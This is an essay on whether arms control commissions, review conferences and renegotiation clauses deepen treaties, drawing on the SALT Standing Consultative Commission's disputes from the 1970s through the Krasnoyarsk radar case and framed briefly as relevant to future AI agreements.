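# Standing commissions, review conferences and renegotiation clauses: whether they make narrow arms agreements grow, and what they offer AI safety

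## What are standing bodies, review conferences and renegotiation clauses?

An arms control agreement is a treaty in which states accept limits on the weapons they build, test or deploy. Some of these treaties provide for later interpretation and changes through a permanent commission, a scheduled conference of all the parties, or a clause requiring the parties to negotiate new terms. It is unclear whether these provisions make a narrow agreement grow. The question matters for AI safety because a first agreement between governments on AI would probably be narrow.

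Treaties need such machinery because negotiators cannot settle everything in the text. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give several reasons why treaty language stays vague. Drafters cannot foresee many of the situations the treaty will have to cover. When they foresee a problem but cannot agree on it, they use wording that each side can read in its own way. Technology and politics also change after the signing. A longer treaty helps only up to a point. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had five articles on two or three pages, while START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, was the size of a telephone book. But Chayes and Chayes argue that precision creates loopholes, and a detailed text needs someone to keep revising and interpreting it.

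Uncertainty also affects whether states sign at all. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect events to change what they gain, and that limiting a treaty's duration can insure them against this. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) found that 60 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 faced high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reported that the typical agreement has an end date but creates no intergovernmental body, such as a standing commission.

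### Standing consultative bodies

A standing consultative body is a permanent commission in which the parties to an agreement meet regularly to settle questions of implementation and compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union created one, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), under the 1972 agreements from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), each government sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission could not impose sanctions. A two-party commission like this can act only if both governments agree. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) contrasts the SCC's design with that of many multilateral treaties, which set up an autonomous organisation to collect data, adjudicate disputes and enforce the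 rules.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Its Article XIII established the SCC but gave it little to decide. The two sides were to "consider" compliance questions, ambiguous situations and proposed amendments. The article's list of tasks uses "agree upon" only for the procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling equipment. Amendments had to follow the same procedure as the original treaty, which meant ratification in both countries. The commissioners could therefore settle how to carry out an obligation, but they could not create a new one by themselves.

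Many questions that governments bring to such a commission start with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors for checking another state's compliance. Under the ABM Treaty, each party was to rely on these sensors, and neither could interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. Later treaties between the two governments added data exchanges and on-site inspections, but each government still analysed the evidence alone and reached its own verdict. Podvig and Woolf stress that these verdicts are almost always matters of judgement, since the data may be ambiguous and the treaty's wording unclear. The term compliance dispute therefore covers any disagreement over whether a party's conduct breaks an agreement, even if the conduct is only ambiguous. If the parties cannot resolve a serious dispute, a party can withdraw from the agreement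 as a last resort.

### Review conferences

A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which all the parties to a treaty examine how it is working and may agree on further steps. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons, held their ninth in 2022. Government delegations attend, and much is arranged beforehand. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the ninth conference had a preparatory committee, eight background documents from the treaty's support unit, and a presidency that rotates among regional groups of states.

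A review conference produces a final document. UN Geneva's *Seventh Review Conference of Biological Weapons Convention Adopts Final Document* (2011) reports that after three weeks the parties adopted a declaration on the articles of the convention and a series of decisions and recommendations. The parties also decide at one conference to hold the next. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) begins by citing the sixth conference's decision to hold the seventh.

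BWC conferences adopt decisions by consensus, meaning that no party objects. A state can consent by staying silent. The rule gives each state a veto, which protects it from the majority, and it makes a vague text easier to adopt than a demanding one.

Whether the conference's decisions bind the parties depends mainly on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure, according to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its conclusions form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). Under these conclusions, a consensus decision can count as an agreement on what a treaty means, provided that the parties agree in substance. They are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it.

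Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have used interpretation to keep the treaty up to date with biology. Delegates at the BWC Review Conference (2011) drafted a paragraph reaffirming that Article I, the core prohibition, applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. Recommendations carry less legal weight than interpretations. At their third conference, the parties agreed to exchange certain information and data, and the UN General Assembly has continued to call on them to take part.

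A standing body can conduct a review without a large gathering. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the SCC conducted the first in autumn 1977, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Renegotiation clauses

A renegotiation clause is a treaty provision, often with an expiry date attached, that obliges the parties to negotiate new terms or decide whether to extend the existing ones. In Article XI of the ABM Treaty, for instance, the two parties undertook to continue active negotiations on limiting strategic offensive arms. A renegotiation clause creates no standing body, so governments appoint negotiators when the time comes. It can't oblige the parties to reach an agreement, and any agreement they do reach binds only those that consent to it.

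Article XI had no deadline. An expiry date puts pressure on the parties to negotiate, because the old terms lapse if they agree on nothing new. It can also make a first agreement possible. Koremenos illustrates this with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas for producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term allowed both groups to sign. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement. Cooperation outlasted each treaty, but these changes were about how to divide the market and did not necessarily make anyone's obligations heavier.

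*Ripe for Renegotiation?* (2020) distinguishes adjusting an agreement within its existing formula from overhauling it with a new formula and possibly new parties. Some treaties make adjustment easy by including a procedure that lets the parties tighten technical limits without a new round of ratification. Chayes and Chayes note that many regulatory treaties put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Some treaties also let a special majority of the parties make technical regulations that bind all of them, often with a right to opt out.

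The table lists the main bodies. For the four commissions, it gives the years in which each existed in law. A commission may have been dormant for part of that time, meaning that it existed in law but did not meet or decide anything. The SCC's mandate ended when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, dates to June 2002.

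| Body | Treaty | Years | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | SALT agreements of 1972, including the ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Both parties must agree |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Both parties must agree |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START | 1994–2009 | Both parties must agree |
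| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | 2011–2026 | Both parties must agree |
| Review conferences | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1975 | Consensus |
| Review conferences | BWC | Since 1980 | Consensus |
| Meeting of the Parties | Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Vote possible on technical adjustments |

### Deepening an agreement and keeping it working

An agreement deepens when its parties accept new obligations. They can widen its scope to include weapons or activities it did not originally cover. They can tighten existing limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 when they reduced the permitted missile-defence sites from two each to one. They can also agree to more verification. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, was the first US-Soviet treaty with intrusive monitoring. An agreement can also grow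 when more states join, or when the parties prolong it or make it permanent.

An agreement can grow in one of these respects without growing in the others. Duration is an especially unreliable sign of how much a treaty requires. Koremenos points out that states may accept a treaty of indefinite length because it is so vague that it requires little of them. She suggests that the short-term coffee agreements committed their members to a larger departure from existing practice than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

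Keeping an agreement working is different from making it grow. Delegates who clear up a suspicious activity, agree how to dismantle a launcher or confirm that an old ban covers a new technique preserve the original bargain without adding to it. Podvig and Woolf credit the US-Russian commissions with resolving numerous such technical issues. Interpretation is harder to classify, because the conclusions annexed by the UN General Assembly allow that a later agreement may narrow or widen the range of possible readings. A workable test for growth is whether a party had to give up, or start doing, anything that the treaty had previously left to its choice.

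A mechanism's success at maintaining an agreement is also weak evidence that it could sustain a deeper one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make this point with a model of two states trading over many periods. Without a treaty, both set tariffs at 100 percent. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a number of periods. In their example, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

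Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and concern trade, but the argument also applies to arms control. A commission without sanctions may work well under an undemanding treaty but badly under a demanding one. Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful, arguing that states seldom break treaties deliberately and that many apparent violations come from ambiguous language, limited capacity or the time that large changes take. If so, consultation can achieve more. The disagreement matters most for the agreements reformers want, under which a state could gain a good deal by cheating.

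### When a device deserves the credit

If the parties to a treaty deepen it after a commission meeting or a review, we need to know what they agreed, in which forum they negotiated it, and whether they would probably have agreed to it anyway before we can credit the commission or review.

The first point is to distinguish what people hope a review conference will achieve from what it does achieve. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (2023), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the ninth BWC review conference "a unique opportunity" to strengthen the treaty. Neither such an opportunity nor a declaration in which the parties repeat earlier promises creates a new obligation.

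Podvig and Woolf note that governments can also discuss compliance through normal diplomatic channels or between senior political leaders, so it matters which forum produced an agreement. If leaders strike a bargain at a summit and leave a commission to write the procedures, the commission earns credit only for the procedures.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without a treaty. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done in its absence. They suggest estimating the latter from the situation at signature or from the earlier trend, and admit that either estimate is crude. Even a crude estimate can change how deep a treaty appears. The ABM Treaty originally set a seemingly severe limit of two missile defence sites on each side, but much of this restraint would probably have come without it. The US Senate had nearly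 voted to end funding for such defences years before, as Podvig and Woolf recount, and the Soviet Union had substantially curtailed its own programme in the late 1960s.

The timing of a new agreement cannot show whether a review conference led to it. If the parties review a treaty every five years, no date is more than thirty months from the nearest review, so almost any new agreement will fall close to one. Better political relations may also produce both a smooth review and a new treaty. According to Podvig and Woolf, most experts believe that US-Soviet relations changed before the two governments changed their approach to arms negotiations, which makes the INF Treaty and START "the result, not the cause" of the change in relations. A government may also delay a concession until a conference gives it an audience, in which case the conference may have affected only the date.

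Selection is also a problem, because states choose their treaties and the clauses in them. States that already expect to keep cooperating have good reason to schedule a renegotiation, so a follow-on treaty may reflect that expectation more than the clause. Downs and colleagues compare this difficulty to judging school orchestras by their mistakes, because an orchestra that has rehearsed less may choose easier music and make no more mistakes than before.

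The official record can also understate a commission's part in a later treaty. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which states explore, redefine and sometimes discover their interests. Years of commission meetings may therefore change what a government wants before its leaders sign a treaty at a summit. Evidence of this would be a delegation that changed its position during the meetings, or wording that negotiators carried from the commission into the later treaty. Without such evidence, it is safer to infer that the governments would have acted anyway.

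## How did the SALT commission settle disputes in the 1970s?

The SCC met in private, but much of its early record is now public. In September 1979, while the Senate was considering the SALT II treaty, the serving US commissioner and his predecessor testified about the commission at a secret hearing. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) prints the declassified transcript, the SCC's founding documents and a July 1979 State Department report on eight American and six Soviet complaints about compliance. Nearly all this evidence comes from the American side, and the administration that supplied it wanted senators to trust the commission with a new treaty. A few other declassified papers provide a partial check.

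### Charter, regulations and privacy

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the SCC seven functions. The parties would use it to consider compliance questions, unintended interference with national technical means, and changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. They would also agree on dismantling procedures and volunteer information that either side thought necessary for confidence in the treaty. Finally, they would consider amendments and proposals for further limits on strategic arms, so on paper the agreements could have grown through the SCC.

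A memorandum of 21 December 1972 established the commission. The commission was to oversee the ABM Treaty, a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The memorandum required at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call an extra one after reasonable notice. The United States called one in early 1975 to discuss compliance. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, recalled that the Soviets agreed without serious reservations.

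The two commissioners signed the SCC's regulations, nine short paragraphs, on 30 May 1973. They took turns presiding, and could write to each other between sessions and set up working groups. When possible, each was to tell the other in advance what he planned to raise. But either could bring up anything within the commission's remit at a meeting, so the other could not keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

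Under the eighth paragraph, the proceedings were private, and the commission could publish them only if both commissioners expressly consented. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, took this as a veto for each side. Graybeal corrected him, saying the American side had made clear while negotiating the rule that no commissioner could stop either government from releasing the results if that government judged publication to be in its interest. In February 1978 the US government published a paper on SALT compliance. The Soviets objected the next month, the Americans explained why the public needed the information, and the Soviets did not formally raise the matter again.

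Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, thought privacy had contributed substantially to the SCC's success. He said the Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room but not "out in the street". Privacy also had a drawback at home. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that voters were more likely to believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with everything.

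The commissioners had little discretion. They carried orders such as the National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974). In a compliance case, US intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, an interagency group assessed it against the text, and the president decided whether to raise it. Minutes of the National Security Council (1975) record that the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense attended a meeting on SALT compliance on 5 March 1975. Graybeal inferred from the Soviet replies that his complaints reached a similar level in Moscow.

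### The launch-control silos

Each side agreed in Article I of the Interim Agreement not to start building additional fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the US government determined that the Soviets were building extra silos of a different design at several of their launch sites. The silos were legal unless they were meant for missiles, in which case they broke Article I.

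When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets answered that the silos were hardened facilities for controlling launches. The State Department report does not date this first exchange. Graybeal said that compliance issues first came before the SCC at the special session of early 1975, but the report refers to "further discussions" in 1975 and 1976, so US officials may have raised the silos earlier through another channel.

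The Americans had no reason to take the Soviet answer on trust, but they could check it. A control post and a missile launcher need different equipment, so the explanation would probably become easier to confirm or refute as construction went on. As the talks continued and more intelligence came in, US analysts concluded that the silos did serve a launch-control function. In early 1977, after reviewing the intelligence again, the US government closed the discussion but reserved the right to reopen it if it saw suspicious activity.

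Neither side changed its conduct or the agreement's text. The commission obtained an explanation and kept the question open, without a public accusation, until the evidence was good enough. This took about four years, nearly as long as the Interim Agreement's five-year term. If the silos had held missiles, the Soviets could have completed many of them in that time.

### Covers over missile silos

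The Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty both banned deliberate concealment, but neither required a side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A government could therefore defend almost any cover as routine.

US officials saw Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes increase substantially during 1974. It had not yet prevented them from verifying either agreement, but they feared it would if it kept spreading. They told the Soviets so, and in early 1975 concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding. The Soviets may have responded to the complaint, but the improvement came so soon after the SCC took up compliance that it is hard to credit the commission with much of it. The State Department claimed only that concealment had stopped growing, not that it had returned to its earlier level.

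The Soviets made a complaint under the same clause. Since 1962 American crews had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main US ICBM, to protect work from the weather. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they modernised and hardened the silos. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather, but Graybeal considered this the one legitimate Soviet complaint.

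In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had always complied. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still blocked their view. In November 1978 they took the issue to the SALT II negotiations, where they argued that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from silos for multiple-warhead missiles. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters.

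Also in early 1977, US intelligence noticed a large net over a silo launcher at a Soviet test range. An agreed statement to the Interim Agreement barred any significant increase in the dimensions of silo launchers, and the net could have hidden such an increase. The Americans first raised this in the SALT II talks. The Soviets maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but they removed the net. In both disputes the accused government denied any breach and then changed its behaviour. The privacy of the talks probably made this easier, since neither government had to explain the change to its public.

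### The SS-19 and the missing definition

Both governments accepted that new ICBM launchers were illegal, so the silo dispute was about what the silos contained. The dispute over the Soviet SS-19 missile was about the rule itself.

Article II of the Interim Agreement prohibited each side from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans mainly wanted to keep the very large Soviet SS-9 out of silos built for the smaller SS-11. They proposed a limit on missile volume, but the Soviets refused, so the negotiators settled for a limit on silo dimensions. This kept the SS-9 out. It could not exclude a new missile that was bigger than the SS-11 but still fit in a permitted silo, and Graybeal told the senators that "no one should have dreamed" that it would.

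On the last day of the talks, 26 May 1972, the US delegation said it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in operation. That missile was the SS-11, with a volume of roughly 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. The Soviets began testing the SS-19 in April 1973, and US analysts later established that it was considerably bigger than the SS-11.

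The United States raised the issue of the Soviet SS-19 missile in the SCC in early 1975. It had delayed partly to measure the missile and partly because US officials disagreed about how to proceed. The US commissioner could say only that the SS-19 was inconsistent with an American statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The State Department reported that the missile did not violate the agreement.

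The two governments then moved the question to the SALT II negotiations, where they were already trying to draw a line between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal approved, because a government that negotiates the same point in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice". SALT II defined the boundary by launch weight and throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry towards its targets, and used the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles. This accepted the missile the Americans had objected to and barred new light missiles larger than it.

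Senator John Glenn worried that the gap was still partly open. The US government had announced figures of 90,000 kilograms for launch weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw-weight, and the Soviets had not responded. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, explained that the United States would use these figures for its own new light missile, and that they did not describe the size of the Soviet one. Graybeal warned the senators never to treat silence as agreement. The definition also never gained the legal force of a ratified treaty in these years. President Carter asked the Senate to delay consideration of SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty was still unratified in 1985 (Noring, Mabon, Landa and colleagues, *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979*, 1985).

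Critics of arms control thought the ambiguities in SALT I were deliberate. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that they reflected Soviet plans for weapons under development. This is persuasive for the SS-19, and Graybeal himself thought the Soviets had refused the volume limit because they knew how large their missile would be. If so, more consultation would not have helped, because the SCC could ask how an agreed rule applied to a silo or a shelter but could not obtain a concession that one side had deliberately withheld.

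### Radar tests and late dismantling

Article VI of the ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against strategic ballistic missiles. Without this rule, a country could have turned a network of anti-aircraft missiles into a nationwide missile defence. The treaty did not define the phrase, but in April 1972 the US delegation stated its own interpretation, which covered radars that tracked a target missile during re-entry but exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation.

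During 1973 and 1974, American observers came to believe that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, had tracked ballistic missiles. The Soviets could have been measuring their own missile tests or taking the first step towards upgrading the SA-5. The system would have needed much more testing, and visible changes to its other parts, before it could defend against missiles. When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or instrumentation. This answer matched the exemption in the American statement, and Graybeal conceded that the statement "may have hurt us".

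The radar activity stopped a short time later. This is the best evidence that the SCC influenced Soviet behaviour, because the Soviets ended a specific practice soon after a private complaint. It is not conclusive, since they may already have collected the data they wanted.

The dispute over late dismantling concerned a rule that the commission had written. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if it retired older launchers. The SCC completed the dismantling procedures in June 1974, and its minutes include the text for offensive arms (Standing Consultative Commission, 1974). Dismantling had to begin by the time the replacement submarine started its sea trials, and an old ICBM launcher had to be dismantled within four months. The dismantled silo then had to stay open for six months so that satellites could see it. Launchers had to be dismantled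 in such a way that restoring one would not be substantially faster than building a new one.

By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle and had missed the deadline on 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted a US demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished. The State Department reported that they kept both commitments.

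According to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, the Soviets should have completely dismantled 67 launchers by early October 1976. At least 39 fully met the procedures. At sites with another 20, the work was essentially complete but some equipment remained. These figures are hard to reconcile with Graybeal's testimony that the Soviets met the four-month deadline after the first lapse. They are more consistent with the State Department's admission that it continued to see "minor procedural discrepancies".

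Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. McCrory added that US intelligence had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. The missed deadline was unusually easy to establish and hard to dispute because the procedures named actions and dates. The Americans did not have to prove Soviet intent, as they did with concealment.

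### Smaller complaints and the scorecard

The remaining complaints were mostly about old equipment, record-keeping or the purpose of a radar. The table lists six of them. Another Soviet complaint, about press leaks before the 1975 special session, concerned the privacy rule.

| Subject | Complaint by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test launchers for missile defence | United States | Soviet notices reported complete dismantling, but several launchers did not fully meet the procedures | The United States asked for accurate notices in future |
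| Radar on Kamchatka, 1975 | United States | Was this a new test range? | The Soviets acknowledged two existing ranges, and the SCC clarified the rule on new ones |
| 177 retired Atlas and Titan I launchers | Soviet Union | Could the United States reactivate them? | US officials described their condition, and discussion ended in mid-1975 |
| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union | Was it a missile-defence radar? | The United States explained its other uses |
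| Abandoned missile-defence site in Montana | Soviet Union | Had US crews followed one detail of the procedures? | US officials showed before-and-after photographs |
| PAVE PAWS radars, 1978 | Soviet Union | Could they support a nationwide defence? | The United States supplied technical data, and the Soviets took note |

The PAVE PAWS exchange involved Article VI's rule that new early-warning radars must stand on a country's periphery and face outward. The same rule was later central to the dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. According to the US government, explanations and photographs were enough to settle such matters in the 1970s.

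The number of complaints is a poor measure of how well either side complied. Buchheim estimated that the SCC divided its time on compliance almost equally between the two countries' conduct, because when Soviet activities attracted too much attention, the Soviets found something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal believed that they had raised the issue of the old Atlas and Titan launchers partly to keep the complaints even. The commission spent only a small part of its time on compliance and most of it on procedures for carrying out the agreements.

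Outside the hearing, Melvin Laird, a former US defense secretary, accused the Soviets of repeated and flagrant violations. Graybeal said that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably". Buchheim said that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or later information had removed the American concern. The cases above broadly fit his account, except for the SS-19, which stayed in service and stopped being a compliance question only because the governments negotiated over it elsewhere.

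### The protocols and the 1977 review

The SCC's first substantial products were two protocols on replacing, dismantling and destroying weapons, one for offensive arms and one for missile defences. The minutes show how much the commissioners depended on instructions from their capitals. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner telephoned Graybeal to say that his instructions had arrived from Moscow. They met at 11 p.m. and settled a last paragraph about which shipyards could dismantle submarines. They reconvened after midnight and initialled the protocols so that their governments could sign them at the approaching summit. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed them on 3 July.

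Two more protocols followed in 1976. One set procedures for replacing missile-defence systems and moving a permitted site. The other was meant to speed up the urgent messages the two governments had promised to send each other under the 1971 agreement on nuclear risk. A joint communiqué of 21 November 1977 recorded the conclusions of the SCC's first review of the ABM Treaty, but Buchheim's account of the commission's work mentions no amendment or new limit resulting from that review.

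The dismantling procedures made the existing agreements more precise and easier to verify, but did not deepen them much. The procedures were legally binding and created duties, including deadlines and twice-yearly notifications, and the SCC could amend those for offensive arms itself, without ratification. But the governments had already promised in 1972 to dismantle excess weapons under agreed procedures. Graybeal said that the executive branch did not ask for the Senate's consent because the documents "posed no new obligation in terms of limits". There is a slightly stronger case for counting the messages protocol as growth that began in the commission, since it came out of discussions that the United States started there in early 1975, but it only improved the means of carrying out an existing promise.

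The Minuteman shelters provide stronger evidence. The Americans gave up a practice they considered legal, and SALT II included an understanding that neither side would cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification. That understanding closely follows the common view the two sides had confirmed in 1977. Such a link between a commission's work and a later treaty would justify giving the commission some credit. However, the obligation was small, and the final American concession came in the SALT II talks.

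Graybeal thought the commission could do more. He suggested that if a third round of SALT stalled, the governments could use the commission to amend the existing agreements on urgent bilateral matters. Article XIII would have allowed them to discuss such amendments there, but in the 1970s they took the larger questions elsewhere.

### The 1974 cut in missile-defence sites

The clearest tightening of the ABM Treaty in these years was the cut to one missile-defence site on each side. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed this change in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Kissinger and Gromyko signed the SCC's dismantling procedures there the same day, but that timing doesn't show that the commission was responsible for the cut.

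The documents suggest that the idea of limiting each side to one site is older than the commission. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that, before signing the treaty in 1972, the SALT negotiators had discussed formally deferring the sites that neither side had begun to build. The Soviets had little interest in a second site to protect missiles, and Congress refused to pay for one around Washington. According to the commission's minutes of June 1974, the papers that the commissioners initialled for the summit covered only dismantling and replacement. An official summary, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), likewise treats the one-site protocol as already signed in Moscow and says the commission still had to write procedures for it.

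The governments therefore appear to have negotiated the cut outside the SCC, in the diplomacy before the summit. Noring and colleagues found that extensive negotiations preceded all six US-Soviet summits between 1972 and 1979, so that leaders would have agreements to announce. That makes summit preparation the most likely setting for the bargain, although it does not show which meeting produced it.

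How these agreements took legal force also shows the limits of the commission's authority. The dismantling procedures took effect as soon as the two ministers signed them. The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974) needed the Senate's approval, which came in November 1975, and entered into force only on 24 May 1976. The SCC finished the procedures for the protocol in October 1976.

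The protocol allowed each side to move its remaining site once. NTI notes that a side could do this only in a year with a scheduled treaty review, so the review clause at least determined when a move could happen. Neither side gave up much. The Soviets kept their existing defence of Moscow, and the United States chose to keep its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which it put on inactive status in 1976.

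## Why did the SALT commission fail over the Krasnoyarsk radar?

In July 1983 a US satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The US government complained in the SCC that year and asked the Soviets to stop building it. They refused, and did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty.

### What the treaty allowed

A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, so it can follow many objects at once. It can give early warning of a missile attack, but it might also guide interceptors in a missile defence. Such radars take years to build, so a government preparing a nationwide defence would have to start building them early, which would give the other side time to notice. To preserve that time, Article VI(b) required new early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward, so that they could not track missiles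 flying over the country.

A separate agreed statement covered large phased-array radars in general. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains President Reagan's instructions for the treaty's 1988 review, lists the five uses the statement permitted: missile defence at a permitted site, missile defence at a test range, early warning under Article VI, tracking objects in space, and national technical means. The statement did not restrict where a country could put a space-tracking radar, and the Soviets relied on this exception to justify the Krasnoyarsk radar.

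The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. It resembled radars the Soviets had already described as early-warning radars, and it filled a gap in their coverage.

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) explains the choice of site using a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. Norilsk, a legal site in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site, and space tracking was the cover story. The breach was therefore deliberate, but apparently meant to save money.

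American critics suspected that the radar was really for missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* argued that it could manage a missile defence battle. Twenty senators cited the inland site as evidence, because a radar there gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning of an attack. But the cost of building in the Arctic explains the choice of site equally well, and Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar was unsuitable for managing a missile defence.

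### From the commission to ministers

The first exchange in the SCC became public through a leaked secret report, described in the Washington Times article *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985). General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar was illegal. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track the flights and landings of crewed Soviet spacecraft and help to verify agreements on the use of outer space. Ellis replied that a radar in that position could not detect the launches or landings of any crewed spacecraft the Soviets were then flying.

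Podvig and Woolf write that Soviet representatives later conceded in the SCC that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space. The concession undermined the Soviet legal argument, but the government still refused to dismantle the radar.

Meanwhile the Reagan administration had begun to publish the kind of accusations that the SCC had mostly kept private in the 1970s. Its 1984 report on Soviet non-compliance called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification. By early 1985 it had charged the Soviets with 14 violations, rated certain, probable, possible or questionable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The administration also had a motive for publicity. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme aimed at defending US territory against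 missiles. Podvig and Woolf note that such a defence was incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and that the accusation helped the administration answer SDI's opponents.

The Soviets in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by installing large phased-array radars at its early-warning sites at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. They argued that Article VI prohibited such radars outside national territory. The Americans replied that both sites were older than the treaty, which restricted only future deployments, and that the Soviets had themselves claimed a right to modernise early-warning radars in this way. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but even a valid complaint about Thule would not have made Krasnoyarsk legal.

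Some Soviet officials knew that the radar contradicted Article VI(b), as Katayev (1986) acknowledged in an internal note that December. In November 1987, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum titled *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They noted earlier Soviet offers to mothball the radar if the Americans did the same at Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they suggested removing the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. They thought the SCC could discuss the other American accusations.

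Also in 1987, the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors largely agreed that the radar could not manage a missile defence, but they found that its location and the direction it faced broke the treaty, and they doubted it would be much use for tracking objects in space.

In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend all or part of the treaty. National security adviser Powell reported in a memorandum, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Opponents of a declaration warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

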